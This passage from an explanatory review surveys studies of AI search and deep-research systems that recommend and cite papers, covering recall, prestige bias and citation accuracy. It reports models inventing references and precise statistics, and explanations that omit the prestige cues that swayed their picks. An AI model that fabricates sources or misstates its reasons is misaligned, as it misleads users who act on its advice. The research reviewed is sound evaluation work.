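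The size of the gap depends heavily on the score at which a paper counts as relevant. Another 38 percent of the human citations scored exactly 2, meaning the cited paper covers the subject as a secondary matter. If those also counted as relevant, the human share would be about 90 percent and the best rerankers' share at least 96 percent.

In the benchmark from *What Should I Cite?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), systems predict a paper's references from its title and abstract. Because citations reflect more than similar meaning, the team trained an embedding model on 400,000 pairs, each made up of a paper and a work it cites. Such a model should be better at finding the tools and datasets that Sahu and colleagues' judge marked down, but it will also learn researchers' citation habits.

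One of those habits is citing people they know. Sahu and colleagues report that humans are 2.5 times as likely as the best rerankers to cite a direct collaborator. They formally define this as citing a paper that shares at least one author with the citing paper, so it largely measures self-citation. Such papers make up 5.1 percent of human citations and about 2 percent of the rerankers' choices. The difference is smaller for papers by other people who have written with one of the citing authors, at 7.0 percent for humans and 5.0 to 5.4 percent for the rerankers.

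In Sahu and colleagues' own data, the citations that share an author scored slightly higher for relevance than the rest (56 out of 100, against 51 to 53), so removing them would lower the human lists' scores. This habit therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap in relevance, though they offer it as part of the reason. Researchers do seem to favor their own circle, but the papers they cite from it are mostly on topic.

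Errors in the answer key can't fully account for the low recall in the other tests. Even if only 51 percent of the papers in TaxoBench were relevant, and everything o3 found was among them, o3 would still have missed about 59 percent of the relevant papers. The true share it missed is probably higher, because survey authors sorted these papers into categories by subject, and papers sorted this way are likely to be more relevant than those in an ordinary reference list.

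### What a missed paper does to the advice

How much a missing paper matters depends on what advice the user needs. An engineer who wants a reasonable way to compress a model may need only one good paper out of fifty. If the system misses a better method, the engineer still gets an acceptable result but never learns that a better one existed.

Missing a negative result is more serious. Suppose three papers report that a technique works and a fourth reports that it fails on small datasets. A system that finds only the first three will recommend the technique with what looks like unanimous support. Every citation will be accurate, but a user with a small dataset will discover the problem only by trying the technique.

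A missed paper can also make a suggestion pointless. Omakase's advice to present the transfer of ideas between domains as a contribution, for example, is worth following only if nobody has published the same thing, and checking that requires a nearly complete search. A recall of 20 or 30 percent may be enough to suggest something to try, but it is far too low to show that an idea is new.

Systems have done poorly on the tests closest to this kind of work. *Inspire* (2026) gives systems 476 open research problems in computer science and checks whether they find the earlier papers that a later solution drew on. The best system scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the most useful papers near the top of the first ten. Systems were better at finding a single useful paper than a broad set of them. A single paper is often enough to inspire a suggestion, but judging whether the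 suggestion is good requires the broader set.

Letting the system search for longer may not help much. In a similar test, *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), about half of the right papers never appeared in any of the agents' searches. Of those that did, about two thirds came from the first search, which used the question as written. In one of the three examples the paper traces, the later searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed the right papers elsewhere. Later searches sometimes helped, and one found a right paper that the search tool had ranked below the top 100. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ran nearly twice as many searches as GPT-5 on the single-paper questions but identified far fewer papers.

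Running the search again can help more, because results vary widely between runs. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven systems each searched five times, with the same instructions, for older studies of how a heart-muscle protein binds calcium. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had the highest average recall, but its individual runs found from 37 to 74 percent of the papers that experts had collected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 5 to 37 percent. Someone who runs such a system only once can't tell whether it was one of the better runs.

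## Do they choose papers for their content or for their prestige?

After a search returns a list of relevant papers, the system has to choose which to recommend. The list often shows where each paper appeared, who wrote it and how many citations it has, and these details can sway a model even when they have no bearing on the user's problem. The experiments in this section measure which papers models pick or name. They don't measure whether users got worse results from a prestigious paper than from an obscure one.

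### Swapping the labels

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) changed these details but kept each paper's title and abstract the same. They wrote 250 research questions, ten for each of 25 computer science topics, and paired each question with ten papers of varying prestige. For each paper, the model received the title, abstract, year, venue (the journal or conference that published it), citation count, and the authors' institutions and h-indices. An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The model had to pick one paper and justify the choice in two or three sentences.

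Each model answered every question with the genuine details and again under two altered conditions. In the "flipped" condition, high-prestige and low-prestige papers traded details. In the "boosted" condition, a paper of middling prestige received inflated ones. The order of the ten papers stayed the same throughout. One question asked how to improve sentiment analysis for product reviews with conflicting opinions, and three of its papers changed like this:

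| Paper | Genuine details | Altered details | Authority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flipped) | NAACL, 767 citations, top h-index 167 | Appl. Comput. Eng., 60 citations, top h-index 7 | 0.912 → 0.157 |
| B (flipped) | Appl. Comput. Eng., 60 citations, top h-index 7 | NAACL, 767 citations, top h-index 167 | 0.157 → 0.912 |
| C (boosted) | EMNLP, 22 citations, top h-index 4 | EMNLP, 110 citations, top h-index 77 | 0.373 → 0.737 |

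The authority score combines all the prestige details on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model used only the titles and abstracts, the swap would not cause it to drop paper A.

Across eight models and almost 18,000 answers, the swap changed 39.2 percent of the recommendations and the boost changed 21.7 percent. The first three models in the table are commercial models that the team classes as frontier, and the other five are small open models.

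| Model | Changed by the swap | Changed by the boost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 |

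### How much of the change is chance?

Jinadu and colleagues attribute every changed pick to the altered details, because nothing else in the prompt differed. But they ran the models at their default settings, under which a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the 39.2 percent is probably random variation. They report no test that measured this variation by giving a model the same unaltered list twice.

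The last column of the table gives a more cautious estimate. Random variation should affect both conditions about equally, so it can't explain why the swap changed more picks than the boost did. By this reasoning, prestige determined at least 10 to 13 percent of the frontier models' recommendations, and about 17 percent overall.

The swap also changed which kinds of papers the models favored, and random variation would not do that. The most prestigious papers made up 30 percent of the candidates. They received 52.1 percent of the picks with their genuine details and 32.5 percent after the swap. The share going to the least prestigious papers rose from 11.8 to 20.2 percent. Content clearly still counted, because the least prestigious papers did not overtake the most prestigious ones even with borrowed prestige.

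The evidence from the boost is much weaker. When a pick changed, it went to a paper with a higher authority score 68.2 percent of the time, which the team takes as direct evidence of attraction to prestige. But the share of picks going to middling papers, which the boost was meant to help, rose only from 20.8 to 22.8 percent. If a fifth of the picks changed and the totals barely moved, many of the changes were probably random. Inflating a paper's citation count and h-indices seems to help it little, at least when the other papers on the list keep their real details.

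The setup was also simpler than a real advice system. The researchers supplied the papers, so the models did no searching. Each model could pick only one paper, whereas a system that recommends five might include both A and B, whichever labels they carried. The frontier models ran without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. All the topics came from computer science, and even within that field the share of picks changed by the swap ranged from 15.7 percent for attention mechanisms to 57.8 percent for text summarization.

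### Which details count most

In a pilot with three of the small open models, Jinadu and colleagues gave all ten entries on a list the same title and abstract, so that only the prestige details differed. Venue had the most influence, with a weight of 0.35 out of 1. The authors' median h-index came next at 0.29, followed by their highest h-index at 0.19 and the citation count at 0.14. The authors' institutions had little influence, at 0.03.

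These weights come from a statistical model that explained only a small part of the variation in the picks. The team did not repeat the pilot with the frontier models, so venue may not be what matters most in those models' picks.

If a model favors prestigious venues, preprints are at a disadvantage. The team's prestige scale scores top conferences at 1 and arXiv preprints at 0.15. Many papers appear on arXiv first and at a conference later, and a system's stored record may list only the preprint. The model could then pass over a paper that it would have recommended if the record had listed the conference.

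### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Each model answered under three sets of instructions. The neutral set asked for the paper that best addresses the question. The mild set told the model to judge technical merit and disregard the authors' fame, their institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong set was more emphatic, added venues to the list of things to disregard, and told the model to judge solely by the abstract.

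| Instruction | Picks changed by the swap | Explanations mentioning prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction lowered the rate in all eight models. The mild one raised it in the frontier models, from 21.2 to 26.0 percent for GPT-5.4, from 27.6 to 32.0 percent for Gemini and from 26.4 to 28.8 percent for Claude. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, but the three together are. The mild instruction doesn't mention venue, so the models may have relied on venue more when told not to use the other details. The experiment can't show whether this is the reason, because the two instructions differ in tone as well as in whether they mention venue.

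Mentions of prestige fell by about three quarters under the strong instruction, while changed picks fell by less than a third. Jinadu and colleagues call this a say-do gap. Random variation probably exaggerates the gap, because some picks would change by chance under any instruction. The boost rate hardly changed (21.8 to 21.0 percent), which is consistent with it being mostly chance. Subtracting it from the swap rate leaves 22.4 points under the neutral instruction and 10.4 under the strong one, a drop of just over half, which is still smaller than the drop in mentions.

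An explanation that doesn't mention prestige is therefore poor evidence that the choice was unbiased. Only 8.3 percent of GPT-5.4's explanations mentioned prestige, the lowest share of any model tested, yet the swap changed 22.4 percent of its picks.

A developer could hide the details from the model at this stage. That would be more reliable than telling the model to ignore them, as is done in BRED, the system that runs its own machine-learning experiments. However, a model may still recognize a famous paper from its title. This may also have happened in the experiment, which may therefore understate how much models favor very well-known work.

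### Is venue fair evidence of quality?

A model that sees only an abstract can't check the experiments, but the venue gives it some information about whether the evidence is sound. Selective conferences reject most submissions after expert review, while arXiv's moderators don't review a paper's methods. The venue doesn't show whether the paper addresses the user's problem. An author's h-index is a weaker sign of sound evidence because it reflects the author's other papers, and relying on it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

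Jinadu and colleagues argue that using prestige counts as bias in their test because the request was for relevant content and the model did not disclose what had changed its choice. They would not call it bias if the user had asked for highly cited work, for example.

This is convincing for the runs in which the model was told to ignore prestige, but less so for the neutral prompt, because a researcher choosing between two papers on the same subject might well prefer the peer-reviewed one. With either prompt, a user would seldom learn that the venue had decided the choice, because fewer than 3 percent of the mentions of prestige in the explanations concerned the venue.

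The 39.2 percent is also not a rate of bad recommendations, because nobody judged whether the new picks answered the questions less well than the old ones. The experiment deliberately attached false labels, whereas real labels correlate with quality to some extent.

In a similar test, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested 12 models on choosing news stories, products and research papers, and reports strong preferences for particular, familiar sources, especially in large models. The frontier models were the least affected in the authority bias experiment, but given this conflicting result, it would be risky to assume that the problem disappears as models improve.

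### Papers that models name from memory

A model without a search tool can name only papers it recalls from training, and it recalls famous ones best. In an early test, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba et al., 2025) removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. The suggestions that were real papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The preference for highly cited papers remained after the study accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

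A larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4o the abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for relevant references for each. About 90 percent of the real papers GPT-4o named were among the top 10 percent most cited for their field and year. More than 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, over twice the rate among the papers' own references. GPT-4o's references were about as close in subject to the original papers as the papers' own references were, so the model was choosing well-known papers on the right topic.

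Part of the apparent preference for famous papers comes from counting only references that exist. In the GPT-4 test, the model tended to invent references where the human authors had cited little-known papers. Excluding those inventions leaves mostly famous papers in the comparison.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models in four fields. The median citation count of the real papers they cited ranged from 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, whereas typical papers in those fields have 50 to 100. However, the prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" or for the most significant recent advances, which partly explains the high counts.

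Models also favor papers that anyone can read for free, and the prompts explain less of this preference. Open-access papers made up 77 to 92 percent of the real papers the models cited, compared with 50 to 55 percent of the published literature. Naser suggests that such papers are more common in training data. The mix of fields probably contributes too. The models invented the fewest references in AI and language processing, where free preprints are common, so that field supplied more than its share of the real papers. A structural engineer has more reason to worry that the best paper is missing, because that field publishes mainly in subscription journals.

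Models can appear to favor either more-cited or less-cited papers, depending on what their recommendations are compared with. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI and compared them with lists of important papers chosen partly by citation count. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the lists, though the study's abstract states that models prefer highly cited work. The researchers also asked the models to name leading scholars and found no evidence that they favored men, white researchers or people from developed countries.

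### Fewer rivals, and older ones

Someone choosing a method also needs papers that disagree with it or offer an alternative. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied how models handle such papers. They removed about 64,000 sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers and had six models fill each gap with a new sentence and real references. Another model then labeled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. A contrasting citation could point to a conflicting result, a competing approach or a baseline that the new method is meant to beat.

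Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 17 percent for the models. When the original sentence was contrasting, the replacement was too in only 35 to 51 percent of cases. Three people who labeled a small sample also found fewer contrasting sentences in GPT-5.1's version, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment alone.

In one case, the original sentence cited a study in which language models failed to use an understanding of other people's thoughts when making decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different paper and wrote that language models can show such an understanding. Both papers are on topic, but a developer deciding whether to rely on this ability would draw opposite conclusions from them.

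The models favored popular papers most when they cited papers for support. When they cited them for contrast, this preference was much weaker, and two of the six models chose papers with fewer citations than the ones humans chose. The larger problem with the models' contrasting citations was age, as the papers were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those humans cited.

That matters for advice about baselines, because a new method may outperform a three-year-old method but not one from last year. All the test papers came out after the models' training ended, so the training data could not have included the newest work, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. When Liu and colleagues counted only cited papers from before 2024, the age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years wider for contrasting citations than for the others.

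People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 percent of cases, compared with at most 1.6 percent for the models.

### What may differ when a system searches

All these results on citation counts, age and open access come from models citing from memory. A system that searches can find papers that weren't in its training data, including papers published last month, so its preferences may be quite different. Naser makes the same reservation.

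Search did not make GPT-5.1 more critical. Liu and colleagues gave it live web search for 599 of the gaps, a third of which originally held contrasting sentences. The model wrote contrasting sentences 10.2 percent of the time with search and 10.9 percent without. They tested only the tone, so the study doesn't show whether search would have led the model to newer or less famous papers.

The preference may even reverse for age. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared the results of AI search tools with a human-compiled list of 102 articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. The tools found recent articles more often than older ones. They also reached some publishers' articles far more readily than others', so a tool may have missed a paper only because it had no access to it. Many articles that the tools described as important mentioned the Spanish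 plume only in passing.

Searching the literature can also introduce the same biases that models show when they recommend papers from memory. For example, OpenScholar searches an open-access collection and uses citation counts, which favors free and highly cited work before the model reads anything.

The order of search results affects which evidence a model reads. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two open models search fixed sets of studies, about 16 per question, for four rounds. They scored each study from -1 to 1 according to which side it supported. Putting the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones shifted the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24, although the available studies were identical. If a system sorts by popularity and the famous papers mostly favor a method, its model may stop searching before it reaches papers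 critical of that method.

Recommendations could also affect citation counts. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) argues that such tools may influence which papers researchers cite. If so, a paper that a system recommends often will collect more citations, and a system that ranks by citations will then recommend it more.

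## Do the cited papers exist and say what the system claims?

A cited paper may not exist, or it may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an example of the second problem. A model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine stayed about 91 percent effective and cited an article by its number in PubMed, an index of medical research. The article exists, but it is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, but it gave the wrong PubMed number. A reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

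The studies in this section measure whether cited papers exist and support the system's claims. None followed users to see whether a bad citation led to a worse result.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers score support with two measures, which differ from the precision and recall of a search. Asai and colleagues use both measures to test OpenScholar.

- Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation whose citations, taken together, support them.
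- Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work. A citation counts if the paper supports the sentence by itself, or supplies a part that the sentence's other citations lack.

Suppose an engineer with little data asks whether to use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The system replies in five sentences with six citations, labeled A to F.

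| Sentence | Citations | What the papers contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Networks memorize small datasets. | A | A reports this | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Dropout reduces memorizing. | B, C | B reports this, C never tests dropout | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3. It adds almost no training time. | D | D never measures time | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4. It helps with both text and images. | E, F | E covers text, F covers images | Yes | 2 of 2 |
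| 5. You should use dropout. | none | | No | |

Three of the five sentences have support, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60 percent. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 4/6, or 67 percent. Many studies combine the two into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 63 percent here. If all six papers are real, a check for existence alone would score this answer at 100 percent.

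The score also depends on which sentences need a citation. If the scorer decides that sentence 5 is advice and doesn't need one, recall rises to 3/4 (75 percent), even though sentence 5 is the one the engineer will act on.

### Invented papers

The best-known figures on fabricated citations are largely out of date. Asai and colleagues asked models without a search tool to answer questions and list the papers they had used. In computer science, GPT-4o named an average of 5.7 papers per answer, of which 4.5 did not exist. In biomedicine, 95 percent of the papers it named did not exist. That is above the paper's headline range of 78 to 90 percent, which Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) repeated when *Nature* published the work in February. OpenScholar's own small model, which cites passages it has retrieved, fabricated no papers in either field.

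Tay explains how a search tool can nearly eliminate invented papers. The system gives each retrieved paper a tag, and the model cites by tag. A script then checks the tags in the draft against the list of retrieved papers and sends the draft back if any tag isn't on the list. The model can't bypass this check, because ordinary code performs it. Tay also looked up 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind. All 100 were real, though about a fifth had wrong or missing details, such as the year. The test was small and informal, but its results are consistent with older studies of similar tools.

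General-purpose chatbots are less dependable. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that the chatbot gave for questions on orthopedic guidelines. ChatGPT-5 fabricated 7.1 percent of them, and only 49 percent were correct in every detail. Fabrication seems more likely in longer lists. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which used questions from cardiology, no tool fabricated anything in lists of up to ten references. In longer lists, 17 percent of ChatGPT-5's references were fabricated, all of them after the eleventh entry.

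The model matters even more. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* found that the rate ranged from 5.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 51.5 percent for one version of GPT-5. It also found that valid citations did not reliably accompany correct exam answers, so a real reference is weak evidence that the advice beside it is right.

### Dead and invented links

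Deep research systems usually cite web addresses, and a model can invent those too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links from ten commercial systems. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed, and they classed the link as stale. Otherwise, they classed it as invented.

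Depending on the system, between 5 and 18.5 percent of the links failed, and between 3 and 13.3 percent were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research system had the highest rates of both and also gave the most links, about 113 per question. For OpenAI's deep research system, 10.1 percent of the links failed but only 3.5 percent were invented, so most of its dead links had once worked.

The figures for invented links may not be lower bounds, as Rao and colleagues call them, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. Readers could also still find a real paper if its title was correct and only the link was invented. The problem is easy to reduce. When the team gave three models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1 percent of the links in the models' final answers were confirmed dead.

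### What experts liked about OpenScholar

OpenScholar fabricated no papers, but its citations often didn't support the claims they were attached to. On questions that required several papers, the version using GPT-4o had a citation F1 between 37.5 and 51.5 out of 100, depending on the field. The version using the small model scored between 42.8 and 56.8.

On computer science questions, removing the reranker, which helps choose the passages, lowered the GPT-4o version's citation F1 from 39.5 to 22.9. Removing the final step, in which the model adds citations to claims that lack them, lowered it from 39.5 to 30.6, so that step improved the score in this test despite its risks.

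Asai and colleagues also had 16 experts compare OpenScholar's answers to 108 questions with answers written by other experts, who spent about an hour on each.

| System | Experts preferred the system | Tie | Experts preferred the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |

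OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the human ones, which may have helped their ratings. Its two versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words in the published study, against 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answers to the human ones, or called a tie, in 75 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for the full-length answers. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the experts' preference, but the share of outright wins may have fallen, since the 75 percent includes ties.

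This comparison is weak evidence of whether the cited papers support the system's claims. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is not enough time to read the cited papers. Asai and colleagues analyzed 59 of the experts' explanations for their preferences and found that 29 percent gave coverage as a reason, while only 9 percent gave citations. Some experts remarked that the papers OpenScholar suggested were old or less relevant than better-known work.

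### Real papers that don't support the claim

Jeong's test is the closest of these studies to taking advice from research papers, because its citations mostly point to papers. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) tried to answer unsolved biomedical questions and could search ten databases for up to ten rounds. Because the questions have no known answer, a model couldn't score well by reproducing an expected source.

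The models gave 4,863 citations, and only 0.7 percent did not exist. Jeong's first count had been more than ten times higher, because it treated a database's temporary refusals as missing papers. A judge model then read the title and abstract behind 4,649 of the real citations and compared them with the claims:

| Model | Citations judged | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper, first judge | Wrong paper, second judge |
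|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The first judge was GLM-5.1 and the second was Anthropic's Opus 4.7. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72 percent of the citations, so the overall figures mostly reflect that model. If each model counts equally, the first judge's rate for wrong papers rises to about 30 percent, though GLM-5.1's contribution to that average is based on only 97 citations.

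Jeong had a judge read the full text for 149 citations, in case the support was missing only from the abstracts, and the rate of "wrong" papers was about the same, at 16.1 percent. People who were not medical experts flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and they agreed with the judges only moderately at best. Until experts check the citations, a fair estimate is that between one in ten and one in six in this set are wrong.

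The partly supported claims in the middle column may matter more for advice. Nearly half the citations supported only part of the claim, for example by reporting a benefit but not in the kind of patient the sentence describes. This share is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 28.1 percent instead in one passage. Some of these claims may overstate a study's scope, which the next section covers.

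Jeong also found a much worse rate in the reference answers that a model had written to help draft the test's scoring criteria. Nearly all their citations led to real papers, but about 74 percent did not support the claims. Jeong therefore did not use those citations as a standard for the other models.

### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, report an even wider gap between how often cited sources exist and how often they support the claims attached to them. The team, from the accounting firm PwC, gave 14 models questions that required web research and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. The questions covered general subjects, so many of the sources were ordinary web pages.

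| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked, but the share of supported facts ranged from 39 to 77 percent. A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages will probably be reassured.

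A claim failed in the last column if the page contradicted it, left it uncertain or didn't mention it, so the column doesn't measure how many claims were true. The method for pairing sentences with citations may also have lowered the scores, because it assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover.

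More searching made the systems' claims less likely to be supported by their cited sources. Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported facts fell from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. At least 92 percent of the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic.

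Onweller and colleagues think that the models mix up which claims came from which source as the amount of material grows. This fits with OpenScholar's tests, in which a small model's answers got worse with more than ten passages. Another possibility is that longer research leads to more detailed claims, which are harder to support with any one page. Either way, the number of sources in a report doesn't show how well they support it.

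### Whether the model has read the paper

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, tested simpler skills. They typed 840 requests into the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and people checked the answers. There were four tasks:

- Citation retrieval: return the reference details for 3, 5 or 10 arXiv papers, given their exact titles.
- Content extraction: find the last sentence of a paper's introduction, count its figures and tables, and copy captions.
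- Paper discovery: find all the arXiv papers on a topic from a given month.
- Claim verification: given links to 3, 5 or 10 papers and a claim about each, decide whether each paper supports its claim.

In content extraction, GPT-5 failed on 73 percent of papers and Gemini on 91 percent. The models often returned text from the abstract when the request was for the introduction. These are the failure rates for the other tasks:

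| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval, 3 papers | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Citation retrieval, 5 papers | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| Citation retrieval, 10 papers | 98% | 78% | 48% |
| Paper discovery | 73% | 80% | 68% |
| Claim verification, 3 claims | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| Claim verification, 5 claims | 23% | 45% | 21% |
| Claim verification, 10 claims | 63% | 72% | 54% |

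The scoring was all or nothing, so one wrong claim out of ten made the whole answer a failure. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each claim right 90 percent of the time will get all ten right only 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). On the same assumption, the failure rates for ten claims correspond to an error rate of about 7 to 12 percent per claim, and those for three claims to about 4 to 6 percent. The true rates per claim are higher if mistakes cluster in the same answers. The models still did worse on long lists, but by much less than the table suggests.

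With long lists of papers, GPT-5 often declined or returned only some of the references, whereas Gemini filled the gaps with invented details. An obvious gap is much less harmful than an invented detail to someone relying on the answer.

In a variation on claim verification, Wu and colleagues bypassed the web versions of the models and supplied the full text of the papers. The models failed in 1 to 3 percent of cases, compared with 12 to 18 percent when they had links. In the web answers, the team found that the search function often fetched several times as many sources as the user had asked about, and these confused the model. The models could evidently judge a claim against a paper quite well when given the paper and little else.

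### Where unsupported claims arise

A deep research system passes information through several agents before it reaches the user. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three such systems whose code is public. In each system, searchers summarize or quote web pages, researchers combine the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator produces the final report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes individual chapters.

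An agent can mishandle a claim in four ways. It can state something that its input doesn't support, rely on input that had no citation, drop the citation, or keep only some of the citations that the claim needs. The last three leave a statement that may well be true but that the reader can't check.

| System | Citation recall | Errors arising in the orchestrator | Errors that are unsupported statements |
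|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the orchestrator wrote the final report and caused most of its errors, usually by mishandling citations. MS-Agent's report sometimes cited the reporter's notes by number instead of the original source, so readers can't look the source up. TrajectoryKit uses a much smaller model throughout, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that don't contain them. These are the most dangerous of the errors for someone choosing a method, because a specific number looks like the strongest evidence in the report.

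The tracing probably undercounts errors from the earlier stages, because it starts from the final report, works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent and the orchestrator both introduced errors into the same sentence, only the orchestrator's is counted. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher made mistakes in 71 percent of its sentences and the orchestrator in 31 percent.

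These systems seem to have the most trouble combining sources. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 4 percent of the extracts it took from single pages, but in 62 percent of the sentences that summarized several pages. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Advice nearly always requires combining several papers, so it depends on the step these systems do worst.

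Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall by about 5 points, from 64.5 to nearly 70 percent, though the standard errors are about 4 points, so the gain could be partly chance. Neither noticeably affected the quality of the reports. Replacing the notes also raised citation precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Before either change, AI-Q's precision was already much higher than its recall, which means its citations were mostly sound but many claims lacked adequate ones.

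The tracing behind these results covered only 20 questions per system, and the judge model's labels matched those of human readers 76 percent of the time.

### Why the figures differ so much

The share of citations or claims with proper support ranges from 7 to 99 percent across studies. Much of this spread comes from how researchers count. In Jeong's data, 37 percent of the citations support their claims if partial support doesn't count, and 84 percent if it does. The studies also use different units. Jeong's percentages are shares of citations, Hirsch and colleagues' recall is a share of sentences, and Wu and colleagues' failure rates are shares of whole answers, which can fail because of a single error.

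The results also depend on the judge. Jeong's two judges disagreed by five points overall on the same kind of evidence, and human readers were more lenient than either. Differences between models are larger. With the same questions and checks, the share of supported facts was twice as high for Claude Opus 4.5 as for GPT-5 Mini.

The subject also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. Rao and colleagues found that 4.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed on mathematics questions and 17.4 percent on healthcare questions. Jeong contrasts the 0.7 percent rate of fabricated citations in biomedicine with a rate of almost 54 percent in a study of mathematical writing by Son and colleagues. But Jeong's models could search medical databases, which may explain as much of the gap as the subject does.

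A developer's claim of "95 percent citation accuracy" therefore means little unless the developer defines accuracy. If it means that the links work, nine of the 11 commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' test reach 95 percent, but none of the ten systems in Rao and colleagues' comparison does. None of the deep research systems in these tests comes close to 95 percent if accuracy means that the cited sources fully support every claim.

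### Fabricated references in the papers themselves

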